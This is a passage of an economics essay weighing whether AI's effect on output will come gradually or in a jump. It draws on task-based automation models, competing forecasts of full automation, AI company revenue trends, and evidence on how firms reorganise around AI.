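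All three results are correlations from a single period. They are consistent with AI spreading from one step of a workflow to the next, but people may also use AI for adjacent tasks because those tasks are similar. None of the tests measured whether firms reorganised abruptly once AI became good enough, so the thresholds remain a theoretical prediction.

### How automating one task affects the others

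In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) consider what workers do with the time that automation frees. As in Kremer's O-ring model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks and does each one better with more time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest.

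In the version that Imas's blog sets out, a job has n equally important tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. Let x be the machine's quality as a fraction of the worker's original quality. If machines take over k of the tasks and the worker spreads the freed time evenly over the others, output is

x^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)

times what it was. The first factor is the effect of using machines for k tasks, and the second is the gain from the worker's extra attention to the rest. If a job has two tasks and a machine takes over one, the worker has twice as long for the other, and output is 2x times its original level. The machine therefore has to be only half as good as the worker was for output to rise.

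The formula also shows why a firm might automate several tasks together. Suppose a worker with ten tasks produces $100 of output a day. A machine can do any of the tasks 70% as well as the worker originally did, and it rents for $100 a day per task.

| Tasks automated | Value of daily output | Left after paying for the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $181 | $81 |
| 2 | $292 | $92 |
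| 3 | $416 | $116 |
| 4 | $515 | $115 |
| 5 | $538 | $38 |

If a job has ten tasks and machines do each at 70% quality, a firm loses money by automating one or two tasks but does better automating three than none. Each added machine improves the work on the tasks not yet automated, which makes the next machine more valuable until machines are doing too much of the job at 70% quality. Automating all ten tasks would cut output to about 3% of its original level.

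If the machines improved gradually, the firm would rent none until they reached about 69% of the worker's original quality, and then it would rent three at once. Output would jump from $100 to $400, but the amount left after rent would be $100 both before and after. As in the translation example, the quantity the firm maximises or minimises changes smoothly, but the amounts that go into it can jump.

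These large gains require quality to keep rising in proportion to the time spent on a task, without limit, which is hard to believe for many tasks. A lawyer with ten times as long to prepare for a meeting will probably prepare better, but not ten times better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives more modest examples, such as a manager who does less scheduling and can think harder about a difficult negotiation. Gans also suggests that firms may adopt a package of tools rather than automate one task after another, but lists evidence of this "lumpy implementation" among the data researchers should collect.

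Once machines do nine tasks out of ten, the worker spends all day on the tenth and does it far better than before, so a machine that only matches the worker's original performance is no longer good enough. But automating the last task removes the need for a person, as with the bookkeeper. The post on Imas's blog points out that a firm therefore has much more reason to spend $10 million on automating a task if it is the last one than if 19 others remain.

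A worker's pay could therefore rise as machines take over more of the job, then stop when they take over all of it. Gans thinks the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the worker is more productive but the firm has a better alternative to employing them. Rising wages in an occupation are weak evidence that its workers are safe from being replaced.

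### Learning from the tasks that machines take over

Gans and Goldfarb assume that people do their remaining tasks better once they have fewer of them. In *Workflows and Automation* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell considers why they might do them worse. He argues that employers combine tasks into jobs partly because doing one task makes a person better at related ones. For example, a bookkeeper who has entered a month's invoices by hand will probably work out faster why the ledger doesn't match the bank statement.

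Trammell's example, in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, is a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, the programmer has to debug unfamiliar code. Suppose each half originally took four hours. A programmer who debugs AI's code at three-quarters of the usual speed needs five hours and 20 minutes, so AI saves two hours and 40 minutes instead of four hours. At half the usual speed, debugging takes all eight hours and AI saves nothing. Below half speed, the programmer would finish sooner by writing the code by hand.

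If AI then learns to debug as well, it saves all eight hours. If the programmer had been debugging AI-written code at three-quarters speed, automating the second half of the job saves twice as much time as automating the first. At half speed or less, the entire gain comes from the second half. Someone who measured AI's effect when it could write code but not debug might then conclude that it was useless to programmers, even though it could already do half their job.

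Trammell cites an experiment by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin that supports the idea that people work less well on related tasks when AI has done part of the job. The experiment doesn't test Trammell's further prediction that automating the rest of the job would bring a much larger gain.

The two theories make opposite predictions about partly automated jobs. If Gans and Goldfarb are right, a lawyer who no longer reviews documents will give better advice, and the firm will benefit early. If Trammell is right, the lawyer will know the case less well, and most of the benefit will come only when AI can give the advice too. Both effects could occur in the same job, and which is stronger probably varies by task. Reading a client's contracts may teach a lawyer a lot about the client's business, while filling in time sheets teaches very little.

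In Trammell's model, the gains can keep growing after machines take over a whole job. If machines also learn by doing, they can apply what they learn in one job to others, across a wider range of work than any one person could master. Automating two jobs would then raise output by more than twice as much as automating one.

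## Can the record so far show how close a jump is?

If AI's gains come late, a small effect today is consistent with a large one arriving in two years, in decades or never. Forecasters have tried to narrow this range by extrapolating from one of three records: the share of work that machines have taken over, the number of major abilities AI has gained, or the money AI companies earn.

### Extending the share of work already automated

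In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil disagreed with using AI's record of automation so far to predict when full automation will arrive. AI had automated only a very small fraction of the economy, he said, so extending the trend would suggest that full automation will take centuries. He attributed this method to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

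Hanson has argued from the steady pace of past automation. Econlib (2011) quotes him saying that "it takes time to slowly chip away" at the jobs humans do, and that no sudden threshold is near. The blogger who quoted him replied that the bottom of a long S-curve also looks like a straight line. A later Hanson post, excerpted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, again describes machines displacing workers at a slow, steady rate.

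But his figure of centuries comes from AI researchers' judgments of technical progress, not from economic data. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He extrapolated from what experienced researchers said about how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. If a researcher answers 10% of the way, for example, the whole distance takes 200 years at that pace.

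Hanson doesn't expect AI's effect to stay in proportion to its past effect either. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he guesses that AGI won't arrive until about 2150 and that economic growth will then become "astronomical". He and Barnett both expect a very large effect to follow a small one, but their dates for it differ by more than a century.

He expects a long wait because he thinks innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, and that even a big insight needs many small ones to make it work. He told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised to meet a researcher with broad experience who thought one more ability would unlock everything else. He granted that past experience stops being relevant if the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives change.

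The share of work already automated can't show how close a jump is. Suppose that in three economies AI has gained one capability every three years, and each new capability has let it do another 1% of all work. In the first economy, every later capability will also add 1%. In the second, all the remaining work requires the same single missing capability, along with those AI already has. In the third, people will go on doing the remaining work whatever capabilities AI gains, perhaps because customers insist on human workers.

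| Year | Each capability adds 1% | One shared capability missing | The rest stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 9 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 12 | 4% | 100% | 3% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 3% |

In year 9 the three economies have identical histories, so extrapolating from those histories can't tell them apart. A forecaster would have to examine what stops AI from doing the other 97% of the work. The economist Daron Acemoglu's answer resembles the last column, at least for the near future. As AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes his view, AI that writes fluent marketing copy has automated a real job, but copywriters are only about 0.17% of American workers, while health care workers, whose tasks he considers hard for AI, are about 13%.

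A long history can still rule out some possibilities. A review in the magazine Reason of a book by Martin Ford, who expects automation to cause widespread unemployment, points out that computer prices fell for 70 years while machines displaced workers at a steady rate. If machines could take over most jobs once computing reached one particular price, the displacement would have come in a burst. The steady rate suggests that this price differs widely between jobs. It is weaker evidence about what happens when computers gain an ability they had lacked at any price.

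### Counting the abilities still missing

Erdil suggested asking instead how many core abilities AI needs and how quickly it has been gaining them. In the same interview, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the automation startup Mechanize with Erdil, estimated that AI had gained roughly one big ability every three years. Over about ten years it had learned to play complex games, then to use language, and then to reason abstractly, write code and do mathematics. The computing used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (between a billion-fold and ten-billion-fold) in that time, or roughly three orders of magnitude for each ability.

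Besiroglu suggested that AI might still need coherence over very long periods, agency (the ability to pursue a goal independently), and a full understanding of images and sound as well as text. If these three abilities take three years each, AI will have them by 2034. If each takes three more orders of magnitude of computing, AI needs nine in total. Besiroglu thought only three or four were left before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output, which is enough for one more ability. Counting the missing abilities therefore gives a date only if they come with time rather than with computing.

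A month earlier, Barnett had made a version of this argument in terms of years. He suggested that if only three or four domains remained, the trend implied a wait of 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that the last three domains had taken nine orders of magnitude of computing, and Barnett called this "a very good point".

In that conversation with Barnett, Erdil also doubted that anyone could list what was missing. He argued that people notice an ability only when AI has become good enough at everything else for its absence to matter. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, used to ask what would happen to an object if someone moved the one beneath it. Models got better at such questions, but no economic transformation followed. Erdil concluded that the idea of "one or two things left" has a poor track record, since people could have said the same in 2010.

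His example of a gap that nobody would have thought to list was a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limits of language models. A folder contains numbered files, one of which holds a password. If any file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. Each look at a file costs a dollar. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. At the time, even models that did well at advanced mathematics opened files at random until they found the password.

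Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* compares AI with self-driving cars and curing cancer, problems whose full size becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. Because progress reveals more work to do, the amount known to remain shrinks only slowly.

This history is a good reason to distrust a confident short list of missing capabilities, but it doesn't prove that the true list is long. People who say every year that only one capability is missing will be wrong until the last one is in place, and their past errors don't show whether that is two years away or fifty. The length of the list also depends on how finely one divides abilities. Besiroglu counted "language" once, though it covers translating, summarising, arguing and much else. A forecaster who then splits "agency" into a dozen parts will get a longer list of what remains simply because the unit has changed.

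### The case for a single missing ability

Patel (2025) argued in June of that year that AI's effect was small mainly because models can't keep learning on the job. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. A human editor who starts at that level improves with practice and feedback, but a model forgets what it has learned about its employer's tastes when the session ends. Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes.

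If this is right, learning on the job is a shared requirement whose absence could hold back a great deal of work at once. Patel later gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. Engineers could train a model to do that, but it isn't worth building a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task. Most jobs consist of many such tasks. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need a separate training process for each one.

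The June essay predicts "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once AI companies solve the problem. Patel's reasons were that AI could then fill whole jobs, and that copies of a model could pool what each had learned, so one system would in effect learn every job in the economy. But he also expected companies to release a broken early version first, and everyone to have plenty of warning. Patel (2025) goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saying that solving the problem "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement", and that human-level learning could take another five to ten years after the first products that claim it.

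Together, the two essays describe AI with a mature form of the ability as much more valuable than AI without it, with years of partial versions in between. Whether the economy would jump depends on how much those partial versions are worth. An AI video editor that remembers half of what it is told may save an employer some time, or it may need so much correction that the employer would rather hire a person.

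In a reply to the June essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that learning was the main obstacle. He said AI did worse on software projects than people who had only three hours. People can't learn much about a job in that time, so something else must have been holding the models back, and he thought it was mostly poor agency and confusion. Patel may have identified the ability AI lacked for podcast editing, while other work required different missing abilities.

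Patel also made dated predictions that anyone can check later. He gives even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 it will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

### Extending what AI companies earn

Unlike a count of abilities, revenue depends on how much customers will pay for each one. Erdil told Barnett in March 2025 that he had probably learned more from revenue than from any test of mathematics or programming. In November 2023 he had expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year, but by March 2025, 2028 or 2029 seemed more likely to him. OpenAI alone was on track for about $12 billion in 2025, roughly three times its 2024 revenue.

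Even the revised forecast now looks too slow. In his post *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier* (2026), the investor Elad Gil reports rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic were each earning about $30 billion a year. These figures are run rates, which scale up a short recent period to a full year, and Gil had no audited accounts. If they are roughly right, the lower of Erdil's two figures was reached about three years after his forecast instead of ten.

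The tens of billions of dollars that customers pay AI companies are evidence against the strictest form of Barnett's argument, in which lacking any one ability makes the rest worthless. The revenue is easily compatible with a milder form, because it is still small compared with what full automation would be worth. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel's December essay put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below what the companies would earn if their models could match those workers. Gil's figures of $60 billion and $30 trillion differ by a factor of about 500, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

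How soon revenue might close that gap depends almost entirely on the growth curve one assumes. Suppose the two companies' combined revenue went from $20 billion to $60 billion in a year. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass $30 trillion in six years, but if it kept rising by $40 billion a year, that would take about 750 years. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes the general objection that a revenue chart can't show whether growth will continue, level off or reverse. Settling that would require an account of what the technology will be able to do, which is what the chart was supposed to show.

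Revenue is also an uncertain guide to how much AI adds to economic output. Competition between AI companies can push prices down so far that customers keep most of the benefit, and some revenue comes from customers switching from other software. Erdil told Patel that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, but that doesn't mean oil is about to transform the economy. Besiroglu said in the same interview that OpenAI reaching $100 billion in revenue would not change his views much, because he already gave it about a 40% chance, but that $500 billion would.

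### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

By November 2026, AI had closed some of the gaps that Erdil, Besiroglu and Patel named in the spring and summer of 2025.

| What AI lacked in 2025 | Where it stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Combining known ideas into new mathematics | Hundreds of important results, including a Millennium Prize problem solved in 88 hours |
| Finding new questions and fields in mathematics | Very little evidence of this yet |
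| Much of the skill needed for AI research | By August, Claude led over 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February |
| Finishing an unfamiliar video game | Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store by 2027 |
| Handling everyday objects | Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027 |
| Learning a job by doing it | Still missing |

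AI improved abruptly at mathematics. In April 2025 Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept of even slight interest, or notice that something in one field resembled something in another. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts that models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, but in 2026 were settling questions that had defeated leading mathematicians for decades. It also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that models have proved a great deal but have not shown that they can ask powerful questions.

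No comparable rise in output has followed. Erdil had predicted this when he told Barnett that mathematics was one input to a process with "probably hundreds of bottlenecks", so automating it would not suddenly produce a stream of new technologies. A few months is too short to test that prediction properly. The events of 2026 also don't refute the idea that adding the last missing capability would produce a large economic gain, because the capability Patel considered decisive hasn't arrived. His complaint in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026) is much the same as in 2025: a model can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

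Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. The forecast changed because Patel now sees a possible shortcut, in which automated researchers without a child's ability to learn work out how to build that ability. Patel had found this "super implausible" in December 2025. In the November essay, Patel argues that it might happen, because AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which AI excels. A laboratory can quickly test whether a new training recipe works, and it doesn't need to understand why. Patel expects AI that is good at such research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

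Cindy Wu, one of the readers Patel answered, objected that turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't game is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters a new game. Those would help researchers recognise progress on general learning, but they don't guarantee that a system will become a good video editor.

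If Patel is right, several missing abilities could arrive almost together, and their number would matter much less. Erdil doubts this. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself many times over using a roughly fixed amount of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Both agreed that even a 10 to 20% chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

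Erdil has repeatedly moved his forecasts earlier. In 2023 he gave about 2063 as the date for AI that can do any remote job. In March 2025 he gave about 2055, and in April 2025 he gave 2045 for nearly the same milestone. His present median for full automation is 2040. The ten-year difference between two interviews a month apart suggests that none of these dates is precise.

In March 2025, Barnett asked Erdil why, if he kept shortening his forecasts, he didn't "update all the way". Someone who weighs evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because they would already have made it. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his views often enough to reveal a bias. Even with his later revisions, there are only a handful of forecasts, all from one person and for slightly different milestones. Extrapolating them to find the date of full automation would repeat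 the mistake of extrapolating revenue.

### What automating remote work would add

Another approach is to estimate what a given set of abilities would be worth, instead of using the record. In a study for Epoch AI, Barnett estimated how much the American economy would grow if AI could do everything a person can do from home with a computer, while robots made no progress.

Barnett had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the tasks in the government's database of occupations, and it classed 34% of them as remote. He then used the production function

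Y = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of other work, α is the weight of remote work, A is the level of technology, and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. He assumed that AI would multiply remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced remote workers would move to other work.

In his pessimistic case, σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. The following steps assume that output, R and N all start at 1 and that α is 0.34.

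1. Remote work becomes so plentiful that its term in the formula almost vanishes. Output rises to 1/0.66, or about 1.52.
2. Half of the remote workers, 17% of the workforce, join the 66% who do other work. N rises to 0.83/0.66, or about 1.26.
3. Output is therefore 1.52 × 1.26, or about 1.9 times its original level.

Barnett rounds this to a doubling. In his optimistic case, with σ at 10, extra remote work can substitute for other work, so output has no upper limit and the economy grows more than tenfold. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the same calculation gives growth of only about 50%.

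Barnett favours the optimistic case, largely because of evidence from the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers began working from home in 2020, and output fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He infers that remote work can easily replace work done in person. But most of those people were doing their own tasks from home. Their success shows that offices were less necessary than employers had thought, but it doesn't show that extra remote work can replace different tasks done in person, such as extra accounting replacing nursing in a hospital.

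Barnett acknowledges this alternative reading, and replies that under it the remote share would be larger and the effect still very large. He cites an earlier study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, which found that jobs people could do entirely from home paid about 46% of American wages. Replacing 34% with 46%, with σ still at 0.5, raises output to about 2.6 times its original level. That supports his claim that the effect would be very large, but not the tenfold figure.

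Few jobs would disappear entirely, because the model classed all five of the most important tasks as remote in only about 13% of occupations. Most of the others would still need someone to be physically present.

The calculation compares an economy before automation with one after it, and gives no date for either. The doubling would add about 7% a year to growth if it took ten years, and 2.3% if it took thirty.

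## What would spread the effect over many years?

Barnett's doubling of output could take ten years or thirty, depending on what slows it down. Some forces spread the gain out, so that no single year brings much of it. Others only postpone the gain or limit its final size, so it could still come as a jump.

### What people can and can't lend to machines

AI Impacts considers an "uneven skills" argument for sudden change, which says that a machine can't replace a person at a task until it is good enough at every part, and that by then it will be far better than people at some parts. For example, self-driving cars that are safe enough to drive anywhere might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars became common.

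AI Impacts replies that machines usually don't have to replace people all at once. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in how well cars find their way. Navigation software is useful years before anyone automates driving because the driver can do the steering.

But AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer reacts quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its quick reactions. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly. The employer saves nine hours of labour early on, and automating the last hour saves only one more. But as long as a person does that last hour, the job takes at least an hour, and the employer can't run it a thousand times overnight.

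### Spending ahead of a known prize

Investors who know that crossing a threshold will bring large returns start spending before anyone reaches it. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second instead of just under. If existing guns fire at 100 metres per second, manufacturers will pay for faster ones until a gun that reaches 500 costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The speed of guns then leaps, but value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The atomic bomb does fit the pattern, because explosive power leapt per unit of weight but not clearly per dollar.

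Suppose the manufacturers in this example did not know where the threshold was, only that it was equally likely to be at any of ten speeds and that reaching it was worth $100 million. Competition would push them to spend as much on each step as the step was worth on average. They would spend $10 million on the first speed, which has a one in ten chance of being right, about $11 million on the second if the first fails, and so on up to $100 million on the tenth.

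Averaged over the ten possibilities, they still spend $100 million, so the argument generally holds despite the uncertainty. But they get the $100 million prize for only $10 million if the first speed is right, and will have spent $293 million if it is the tenth, so a jump in value is possible in any particular case. If nobody suspects that a threshold exists, nobody spends ahead of it, and the entire gain is unexpected.

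AI falls in between, because investors expect full automation to be profitable but, if Erdil is right, nobody can list the capabilities it still requires. Unlike guns, a model can be copied cheaply once its developer has paid to train it. Early spending may use up the developers' profits, but competition can still push the price down to the cost of running the model, and customers would then gain suddenly. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect smooth returns on AI investment than to expect smooth growth in output.

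### When workflows change at different dates

Total output will rise smoothly even if each workflow switches to AI abruptly, provided the switches are spread over enough time. Suppose the switch dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the switches together double output.

| Standard deviation of the dates | Time for the middle 90% to switch | Share of the gain in the busiest year | Growth from AI that year |
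|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 38% | 29% |
| 3 years | 10 years | 13% | 9% |
| 5 years | 16 years | 8% | 5% |
| 10 years | 33 years | 4% | 3% |

With a standard deviation of one year, the busiest year alone puts output about 13 years ahead of a 2% trend, which AI Impacts would count as a moderate discontinuity. With a standard deviation of five years, the busiest year puts output less than three years ahead.

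AI Impacts points out that machines won't overtake all workers at once, partly because workers vary in skill and the gap between people and machines varies by task.

The cost per worker of adapting a general AI system to one customer's needs also differs between firms. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a suitable computer vision system would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers. In the computer vision model from Lashkari and colleagues' *AI and Scale* (2026), differences in scale account for about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over workers.

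The Brookings analysis covers 414 tasks that computer vision could take over in some way. It finds that the tasks worth automating at existing costs account for only 23% of the pay for all 414. The most a system could cost and still be worth using ranges from at least $100 million for some tasks to less than $1,000 for others. If the cost of a system halved every year, it would take about 17 years to fall from $100 million to $1,000, so even very rapid progress would spread adoption over more than a decade.

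### One model for many workflows

A general model could supply the same missing capability to thousands of workflows in the same month, so their dates may be less spread out than the table assumes. Uncertainty about when that will happen doesn't spread the effect. A forecaster may be unsure by ten years in either direction about when AI will learn on the job, but if most workflows lack only that ability, they could still switch together.

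Sharing a system also removes much of the cost difference between large and small firms. Brookings estimates that if AI providers served whole industries at competitive prices, the share of computer vision work worth automating would rise from 23% to as much as 88%. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a later study by a partly overlapping team, finds that only about 11% is worth automating when each firm pays for its own system. It also finds that this figure rises sharply when the whole economy shares one system, and that firms that then adopt it usually automate most of the task. Both studies cover systems that developers train further for each task. A general model that didn't need this training would bring firms' adoption dates even closer together.

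AI Impacts argues that easy copying does not by itself make change sudden. Nearly all software is easy to copy, but a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse and already has many copies. Copying can therefore amplify a jump in quality but not create one. This argument is persuasive about what AI can do, but less so about how firms use it. A slightly better model could be good enough for many firms to stop checking its work, especially if they all use the same model for similar jobs.

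### Reorganising the firm

Buying an AI system is often easier than reorganizing a firm to use it. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that technologies as broad as electricity, computing or AI pay off only after firms also redesign their processes, retrain their workers and develop new products. National accounts record the cost of much of this work but not the value of what it creates.

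Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Each of the other 90 produces as much as before, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. When they return to their usual jobs, the new process lets everyone produce 20% more. Measured output rises from 90 to 120, or by a third. The statistics first understate the firm's progress and then overstate it, so measured productivity traces a J-shaped curve.

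The 2021 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that American productivity, meaning output relative to combined labour and capital, would have been 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017 if the hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software were counted.

AI can also cause real disruption to production, not just measurement errors. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33% less productive than otherwise similar plants. They also had more half-finished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and shed workers.

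That comparison may understate the harm, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore used differences in AI use that came from whether plants lacked AI expertise. By this method, the same increase in AI use lowered productivity by about 44%. The figure applies to plants whose decision to adopt AI could have gone either way, not to typical users, and it holds only if AI expertise affects productivity in no other way. It is much better evidence that AI can cause serious disruption than of how much disruption it usually causes.

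Businesses that adopted AI early and survived did better later. Between 2017 and 2021, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker. But these results leave out businesses that closed, and the data don't show when each business adopted AI or when its gains overtook its losses. The data also predate the wide use of language models. Plants used AI for tasks such as inspecting products and forecasting sales, and McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021.

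Brynjolfsson thinks the United States as a whole may be on the rising part of the J-curve. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the country is entering a "harvest phase". He bases this on his estimate that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. One good year is weak evidence of a turning point, since productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons.

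How much reorganisation smooths AI's effect depends on how much the delays vary between workflows. Delaying every workflow in the table by three years would only postpone the jump by three years. If the delays varied independently with a standard deviation of three years, the largest share of the gain arriving in any one year would fall from 38% to 13% in the case with the most closely spaced dates. McElheran and colleagues' results suggest that delays vary, because older plants lost much more than younger ones. About half of the older plants' loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures and telling staff about production targets.

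### An AI worker that firms can simply hire

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that sufficiently capable AI would let firms avoid most of this reorganisation. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he describes a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company as a new employee does. It would attend video calls, message colleagues, use the company's software and work independently for weeks to finish a project. A firm could give it an existing job without the workflow changes and new infrastructure that weaker models require.

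Aschenbrenner expects a "sonic boom" when AI becomes a drop-in worker, which firms could use much like a remote employee. Fitting weaker models into firms may take longer than developing the drop-in worker, so much of those models' value would still be unrealised when it arrived, and the increase in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

Suppose a weaker model could raise a firm's output by 20%, but only after ten years of steady reorganisation. If a drop-in AI worker that raises output by 50% arrives after three years, the firm's gain jumps from 6% to 50%, compared with 20% to 50% if it arrives after ten. Slow integration of the weaker model therefore makes the jump larger, even though slow integration is usually a reason to expect gradual change.

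McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that it requires "systemic change". The evidence comes from factories, where AI has to fit with machinery, stocks of parts and workers' habits. That evidence is less relevant to a system that can use the same email account and instructions as the person it replaces.

A drop-in AI worker would at first provide only the value of the existing job. A building firm that replaced its bookkeeper with an AI could stop paying that salary almost at once. The firm would benefit further from having up-to-date accounts every morning only after the owner had learned to use them, perhaps by pricing new jobs differently. Savings on wages could therefore arrive suddenly, while the gains from new ways of working could take years.

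The argument also covers only jobs that people can do remotely. Robots that can fully clean an ordinary suburban home are still years away, according to Epoch AI's study of remote work. Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics may take longer, but expects automated AI researchers to remove the remaining obstacles quickly. If they don't, the boom would be confined to remote work, and the need for physical work would limit its effect on output.

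### Computing power, law and customers

A drop-in AI worker needs chips to run on. If the world's chips could run a million such workers at first and that number doubled every year, it would take almost six years to reach 50 million. Employers would compete for the first million, which would keep the price high and put those AI workers in the most valuable jobs. The gains per AI worker would be largest at the start, but the number of people replaced would grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

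AI Impacts describes an argument that the chips might already exist. Training an AI system takes much more computing than running one copy, so a developer that can train one will probably have enough hardware to run a great many copies. AI Impacts answers, as it does to the argument about copying, that these copies would mostly replace slightly worse systems. The supply of chips would therefore limit a new model much less if it replaced an older one on the same machines than if it created a large new demand for computing.

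Laws can slow the effect or concentrate it. Aschenbrenner expects that regulation or public choice could easily delay the use of AI in medicine and law. If countries and professions relaxed their rules at different times, the effect would spread out. But if a single law required a human signature on every tax return, repealing it could let years of accumulated improvement take effect in one day.

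Cost held back AI in American factories far more often than regulation did. In the 2021 survey, according to an earlier draft by McElheran and colleagues, about 43% of plant managers said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 28% had trouble finding a use for it. Only about 1% mentioned uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. Hospitals and law firms would probably answer differently.

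Some customers will also prefer a person even when a machine does the job equally well. If that preference never changes, it limits the size of AI's effect but doesn't slow the automation of other work. It spreads the effect over many years only if customers come to accept machines gradually, for instance if people who grow up with AI tutors are more willing to use one for their own children.

### Why the last tasks may take longest

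Automation could also slow down near the end because AI lacks data on the tasks that remain. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product, whether people or machines do it. Workers therefore help to train their own replacements. In the simplest version, a machine's productivity at a task is

f × D^η

where D is all the data the task has produced so far, f is how useful that data is, and η is a number between 0 and 1. Because η is below 1, each doubling of the data raises productivity by the same percentage, which is less than double. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a machine or a worker.

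If tasks are not too easy to substitute for one another (σ below 1/η), machines eventually take over nearly everything. But in the long run, the share of tasks left to people shrinks only in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. Farboodi and colleagues use an η of 0.2 in their simulations, which makes the exponent −1/4. Halving the share of tasks that people do then takes another 15 times as long as all the time that has already passed. In one simulation, automation seems to rise suddenly when plotted over a very long period, then slows noticeably once machines do about 95% of tasks. When Farboodi and colleagues magnify the early part of the same curve 100,000 times, it is almost a straight line.

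Machines could do the last tasks in this model, but people keep them because human labor is cheaper. Switching each task to machines therefore saves little at first, and most of the economic gain can already have arrived while people still do a long tail of work.

Data from one task can also help machines with another, as when training on code improves a model's general reasoning. Farboodi and colleagues show that if data from each task helps with every other, directly or through other tasks, machines eventually take over nearly all tasks, no matter how easily one task can substitute for another. But in their simulations, this sharing gives automation a one-time boost without changing its long-run pace.

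Sharing data between tasks can delay automation in parts of the economy. Suppose software tasks produce data that is very useful for other software tasks but not for nursing. As machines get better at software, investors earn more by using their machines there, so they automate nursing later. This is a reason to doubt that one general model would transform every industry at once, although this reasoning depends on a fixed supply of machines.

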